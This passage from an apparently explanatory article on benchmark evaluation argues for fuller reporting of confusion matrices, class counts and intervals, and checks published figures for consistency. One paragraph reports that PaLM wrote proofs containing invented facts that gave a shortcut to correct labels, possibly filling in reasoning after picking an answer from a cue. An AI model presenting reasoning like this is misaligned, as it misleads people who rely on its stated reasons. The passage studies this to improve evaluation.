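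Shuffling the correct premises should leave the answer unchanged. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered Llama3-8B's by 3.3, so neither model depended much on premise order. A word-overlap rule wouldn't depend on order at all, so this test can't exclude that rule either.

A more selective change would remove one premise that the proof needs and leave the statement's words in place. If no other proof remained, a true statement would become undetermined while the text stayed nearly the same. A model that relied on word overlap would give the same answer before and after.

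### Defining the options and reading the proofs

Defining each answer in the prompt can show whether a model misunderstood the task. Singh and colleagues found that definitions raised recall on NormAd-ETI's Neutral items, but so did a vague invitation to use "neither". A gain after adding definitions shows that a model can follow the intended rule better when the prompt states it, but doesn't show which rule the model used before. ClosureBench already defines its rules in detail, so missing definitions can't explain its remaining errors.

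All of these tests need someone to suspect a particular rule or cue first. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal substitutes nobody suspected. Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 difficult ProofWriter items that PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, had labeled correctly after writing out its steps. The proofs were correct in 28% of cases. In 48% of cases the main fault was an invented fact or rule, and most of these inventions gave a shortcut to the right label.

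Kazemi and colleagues traced one of the shortcuts to the rules in the puzzles. In 9.2% of the items that needed at least one step of reasoning, the conclusion of some rule was identical to the statement in question. The statement was true in 98.9% of those items, so answering "true" without checking that the rule applied would usually be correct. For several of them, the model had invented a fact that immediately made the statement true. The sample contained only true and false items, so it provides no direct evidence of how the model handled unknown ones. A correct written proof would be better evidence than a correct label, but the model might still have chosen its answer from a cue and filled in the proof afterwards.

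Researchers can also search for unknown cues with simple classifiers, but a failed search is weak evidence that there are none. On JustLogic, two classifiers that received both the premises and the statement scored 37.0% and 38.4%, hardly above chance. A score of 63.2% was possible from the statement alone, so both classifiers missed a cue that was in their input. Fixing the cues that researchers find may also leave others in place. Chen and colleagues note that drawing uncertain statements from the premises would defeat the word-overlap rule, but a model could still recognize many of them because they lack the introductory phrase.

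## What a reported score must include

Several answering rules can produce the same accuracy, and some even produce the same confusion matrix. Readers can test for these rules only if the published result is detailed enough. This table lists what an adequate report includes and the explanation each item helps rule out.

| What to publish | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, with a definition of each answer | The wording left the model unsure what the third answer meant |
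| The number of items in each class | The score mostly reflects how common each class is |
| The full confusion matrix in counts, with a column for refusals and unreadable outputs | The scoring method produced some of the errors |
| The predicted share of each answer | The model favors or avoids an answer whatever the item |
| Recall and precision for each class, with intervals | One class failed, or a few lucky items made it look good |
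| Scores of constant answers and substitute rules on the same items | A model could reach this score without following the stated rule |
| Accuracy on diagnostic and paired items | The model applied a particular substitute rule |
| The gold label and model output for every item | A pattern that nobody tabulated explains the errors |

A reported score must include the prompt, because two teams that word it differently can get similar accuracy but very different recall on one class. Chatrath and colleagues revised the guidance on ambiguous cases in the prompts for CliniCARE-Bench, their test on patient records. Recall on the "medically ambiguous" class roughly tripled, but accuracy hardly changed.

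Unreadable outputs need their own column in the confusion matrix because they can make a model look more cautious than it is. In CliniCARE-Bench, a missing verdict counts as wrong, but the over-commitment rate includes only definite verdicts on indeterminate cases. Suppose a system would have given definite verdicts on 15 of the 150 indeterminate cases but crashed on them instead. Its over-commitment rate would fall by 10 points, although its judgment had not improved.

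Baselines should be scored on the same items as the model, since a substitute rule's score depends on the items in the test. Random guessing is often too weak a baseline because a model may beat it without seeing the premises, as GPT-4 did when Chen and colleagues tested it on FOLIO.

Item-level outputs let readers regroup the answers in ways the evaluators didn't consider. Stanford AIMS Lab's *multi swebench*, a database of results on programming tasks, lists whether each system's attempt was correct and what share of attempts solved the task. That is enough when a system either solves a task or doesn't. On a three-class benchmark, readers also need the model's answer, because "incorrect" doesn't show whether the model answered "true" or "false" to an undetermined item.

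ClosureBench's public files include the scored results and the reason for each gold label, such as an explicit denial or a missing fact under the local rule. Readers can use these to regroup the results, but they can't check how the scoring program interpreted an unusual output because the files leave out the raw responses.

### A compact report for Model A

Model A's confusion matrix supplies about half of such a report. Bracketed ranges are 95% intervals, and a dash marks anything the matrix alone can't supply.

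| Content | Model A |
|---|---|
| Prompt and definitions of the answers | – |
| Class counts | 450 true, 450 false, 100 undetermined |
| Answers to true items (true / false / undetermined) | 423 / 27 / 0 |
| Answers to false items | 18 / 432 / 0 |
| Answers to undetermined items | 18 / 80 / 2 |
| Refusals and unreadable outputs, and how the scorer treated them | – |
| Predicted shares | 45.9% true, 53.9% false, 0.2% undetermined |
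| Recall, true | 94.0% (91.4 to 95.8) |
| Recall, false | 96.0% (93.8 to 97.5) |
| Recall, undetermined | 2.0% (0.6 to 7.0) |
| Precision, true | 92.2% (89.3 to 94.3) |
| Precision, false | 80.1% (76.6 to 83.3) |
| Precision, undetermined | 100% (34 to 100) |
| Always "true", always "false", always "undetermined" | 45.0%, 45.0%, 10.0% |
| Closed-world reader with no other errors | 90.0% |
| Word-overlap rule and other cues in the text | – |
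| Accuracy on items diagnostic for the closed-world reading | 2 of 100 |
| Answers to statements paired with their negations | – |
| Item-level outputs | – |

The diagnostic accuracy equals the recall of the undetermined class because a model that makes the closed-world assumption gets every undetermined item wrong. Item-level outputs that show which statements were negated would help distinguish this assumption from a general bias toward "false". If the prompt never defined "undetermined", the missing definition could also explain Model A's errors.

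### How many items a class needs

The intervals in the report for Model A use a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson. If a model gets k of n items right, p̂ is k ÷ n and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 2 correct items out of 100, this gives 0.6% to 7.0%. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible values because recall can't be negative. The simpler formula works poorly near 0% and 100%, and a neglected class's recall tends to be near 0%.

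The interval for precision depends on how often the model predicted the class, not on the size of the class. Model A answered "undetermined" twice and was correct both times, which is consistent with a true precision anywhere from 34% to 100%.

When a model gets none of a class's n items right, the upper limit on its true recall is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small. This is the largest recall r for which the chance of missing all n items, (1 − r)ⁿ, is at least 5%.

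| Items in the class | 95% interval if half are correct | Upper limit if none are correct | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 33% to 67% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 0.7% | 0.75% |

On NormAd-ETI, Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of 797 Neutral items right when the prompt named only a country. Its true recall on such items is therefore probably below 0.4%.

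The rule also applies to perfect scores. GPT-6 Astra abstained correctly in all 36 of its runs on EarthRecord. If those runs were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as 8%. But the runs covered only 12 questions, and with 12 independent questions the upper limit is 22%.

Repeating a question mainly measures how stable a model's answers are. When Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on 148 cases, each system gave the same wrong verdict every time on 13.5% to 20.9% of them. More runs would have made those errors look more certain without showing how the systems perform on new cases.

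Published "±" figures can make a score look more precise than it is. Belardinelli and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 62.15% ± 1.20 on the local items whose answer is "false". The 1.20 is the standard deviation over three runs of the same 96 items. The Wilson interval for 96 items runs from about 52% to 71%. Even that may be too narrow, since it assumes the items are independent, and these come from a limited set of templates.

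### Sixteen systems and 27 ambiguous cases

In CliniCARE-Bench, the 16 recalls for "medically ambiguous" range from 33.3% to 70.4%, and each matches a whole number of cases out of 27, from 9 to 19. They would also fit a class of 54, but the recalls for "lack of data" rule that out. The two indeterminate classes total 150 cases, so "lack of data" must have 123 cases if "medically ambiguous" has 27, or 96 if it has 54. The "lack of data" recalls all match whole numbers out of 123, and several don't fit 96.

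With 27 cases, one verdict changes recall by 3.7 percentage points. Ten of the 16 systems got 13, 14 or 15 cases right. The 95% confidence interval for 15 of 27 is 37% to 72%, and 14 of the 16 systems have observed recalls within it.

Comparing two intervals is a crude test because every system judged the same cases. The exact McNemar test is better, and it uses only the cases that just one of the two systems got right. If the systems are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. The result depends on how their errors overlap, so the test requires item-level outputs.

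The totals still limit which differences the test could detect. Two systems must differ by at least six cases to reach the usual 5% significance level, even if the weaker one gets no case right that the stronger one gets wrong. Only 15 of the 120 pairs differ by that much. The largest gap is between Qwen 3.7 Plus, with 19 correct, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 9. The p-value for this pair lies between 0.002 and 0.08, depending on how many cases both got right.

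Testing 120 pairs of systems will also produce some significant results by chance. The Holm correction, a standard adjustment for this, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 120, or about 0.0004. No pair can meet that requirement, no matter how the two systems' errors overlap, so the 27 cases can't establish that any system is better than another at recognizing ambiguity.

Chatrath and colleagues also warn against ranking systems by recall on the 14 ambiguous cases in their smaller set of 148. They compared overall accuracy on the 148 cases for all 120 pairs of systems and found 11 significant differences before the Holm correction and none after it.

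The ambiguous cases are also clustered by scenario. To build the smaller set, the team took up to two cases of each verdict from each of 25 clinical scenarios. This produced only 14 ambiguous cases, so the 27 in the full set come from at most 13 scenarios. A system that misreads one scenario may get several of its cases wrong, so the Wilson interval is probably too narrow.

Comparisons with people need the same care. On JustLogic, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 all scored above the human average of 73.0%. Chen and colleagues tested these leads using only the 42 questions that the human participants had answered. After correction, only DeepSeek R1's lead was significant, although it had the lowest overall score of the three.

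### Checking a paper from its counts

The argument used to recover the class of 27 is a consistency check. Brown and Heathers (2017) made this kind of check well known in psychology with *The GRIM Test*, which checks whether a reported average of whole-number scores is possible for the stated number of participants. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) applies the same idea to classifiers by testing whether any confusion matrix of the stated size could produce all the reported scores after rounding.

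Counts also let readers work out figures that a paper leaves out. Claude Opus 5 recognized 81 of the 123 "lack of data" cases in CliniCARE-Bench and 17 of the 27 ambiguous ones. It answered "yes" or "no" on another 48 of these 150 indeterminate cases. That leaves 4 cases where it chose the wrong kind of indeterminate verdict or returned none. This remainder is between 4 and 13 for every system, so systems that got an indeterminate case wrong usually answered "yes" or "no".

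Dividing the number of correct answers in a class by the precision for that class shows how often a system gave that answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest recall on ambiguous cases, 19 of 27, with a precision of 34.5%, so it must have called 55 cases ambiguous, about twice as many as there were. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified only 11 of the 27, but it called just 17 cases ambiguous.

Sometimes a few published scores are enough to reconstruct most of a model's errors. In a part of ClosureBench called Ask/Act, the model approves a request if the statement is true, denies it if the statement is false, and asks for more information if the answer is unknown. Belardinelli and colleagues report three figures for Mistral Medium 3.5:

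- accuracy was 92.98% on 960 items, which means about 67.4 errors per run;
- it asked for information in 23.38% of the cases where a missing fact counted as false, and there are 288 such cases, so it made about 67.3 unnecessary requests;
- the F1 score for requests was 89.53%.

Nearly all the errors were therefore unnecessary requests, and the model must have made almost all of the 288 necessary ones. The F1 score should then be 2 × 288 ÷ (288 + 288 + 67.3), or 89.5%, which matches the published figure. The model's recall for requests was about 100% and its precision 81%.

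One figure in the same paper fails a similar check. Every failed ClosureBench scenario contains at least one wrong answer, so there must be at least as many errors as failed scenarios.

| Model or baseline | Accuracy | Errors per run | Failed scenarios per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 61.3 | 43.3 |
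| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 93.0 | 60.0 |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 188.4 | 141.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 276.7 | 157.7 |
| First fixed baseline | 70.00% | 288 | at least 192 |
| Second fixed baseline | 90.00% | 96 | at least 192 |

All six models and the first baseline pass. The second baseline has a reported accuracy of 90.00% but is also reported to fail all 192 scenarios in which the answer depends on the rule. That would mean at least 192 errors in 960 items, so its accuracy could be at most 80%.

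On the stated counts, the second baseline's two figures can't both describe the same 960 answers. Reading every local item as open-world would produce the 90.00% but not the 0%, so the 0% may be the mistake, or the baseline may be defined some other way. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results for the six models, but it matters to anyone who cites the baseline as proof that a model can score 90% while ignoring the stated rule, because a model that fails every such scenario can score at most 80%.

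### Reporting guidance and model system cards

*Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) recommends breaking results down by features of the test items and publishing the result for every item. For a benchmark with an undetermined class, the most basic of these features is the gold label. Testing for a substitute rule also requires baselines and diagnostic items.

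Developers already separate the undetermined class on *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a widely used test that measures social bias with questions about two people, such as which of them was bad at math. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't settle the question, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds a sentence that settles it.

OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), a document describing the model's safety tests, reports results for the ambiguous and disambiguated questions separately. An early release, o1-preview, answered 94% of the disambiguated questions correctly, compared with 72% for GPT-4o, but did worse than GPT-4o on the ambiguous ones because it chose "unknown" less often. A single average would have combined the gain on one class with the loss on the other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) also separates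 the two kinds of question.

Accuracy on the ambiguous questions and accuracy on the disambiguated questions are both necessary. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100% on the ambiguous questions and show no bias there, and only its 0% on the disambiguated questions would reveal that it gives the same answer every time.

BBQ's bias score adds information about the errors. For ambiguous questions it is

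(1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1),

where b is the share of definite answers that match the stereotype. If accuracy is 90% and the bias score is 4%, then 2b − 1 is 0.4 and b is 70%. A bias score near zero can mean that the model rarely gives a definite answer, or that its definite answers are evenly divided. Readers who have only the bias score can't tell which.

### Objections to fuller reporting

A leaderboard needs a single number to rank systems, but researchers can publish the confusion matrix counts as well. Opitz accepts the need for a single number, although he notes that a classifier has no measure of success as clear as a marathon runner's time. For CliniCARE-Bench, a matrix with four verdicts and an extra column for unreadable outputs has 20 counts per system. The 320 counts for all 16 systems would fit in a small file.

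The counts also show that the ranking can depend on the metric. On CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 5 in accuracy by only four cases in 750, while Claude Opus 5 leads in macro F1, 0.701 to 0.699. Both differences are too small to be a good reason to prefer one system, and someone who needs reliable "medically ambiguous" verdicts would learn more from the confusion matrix.

Recall for a small class is noisy, but publishing it with its interval lets readers see how noisy it is. Averaging doesn't remove the noise, and a macro average can amplify it. The 27 ambiguous cases in CliniCARE-Bench are 3.6% of the benchmark but carry a quarter of the weight in macro recall, so one more correct or incorrect answer among them changes that average by 0.9 points. If a class is too small for its recall to be useful alone, evaluators can also report a combined figure, such as recall over all 150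 indeterminate cases, while keeping the separate counts.

A small sample can also be enough to detect a large failure. Model A's interval of 0.6% to 7.0% comes from only 100 items, but it shows that the model misses most undetermined items. A small class is a much bigger problem when the aim is to rank systems with similar recalls.

Confusion matrices, class counts, recalls and predicted shares reveal no test items, so the most serious objection, contamination, does not apply to them. Contamination happens when test items enter a model's training data and raise its later scores. The risk comes from publishing the items or outputs that quote them. Belardinelli and colleagues advise future users of ClosureBench to check for contamination now that the data are public.

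Evaluators can reduce that risk by replacing each item's text with a random identifier. The file would still contain each item's gold label, the model's answer, whether the statement is negated, and which substitute rules would get the item wrong. Readers could use it to rebuild the confusion matrix, run paired tests and score diagnostic items. They couldn't look for new cues in the wording or check the gold labels, so some outside researchers would still need access to the full text.

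CliniCARE-Bench is an example of this divided access, though mainly to protect patient privacy. Chatrath and colleagues plan to publish the scenarios, scoring code and judge prompts, and to give the patient-linked material only to researchers who complete the required training and sign a data agreement. When a program generates a benchmark's items, its makers can instead publish all the old items and outputs, then test later models on new items from the same program. This protects against memorized answers, but a model could still learn the program's templates.
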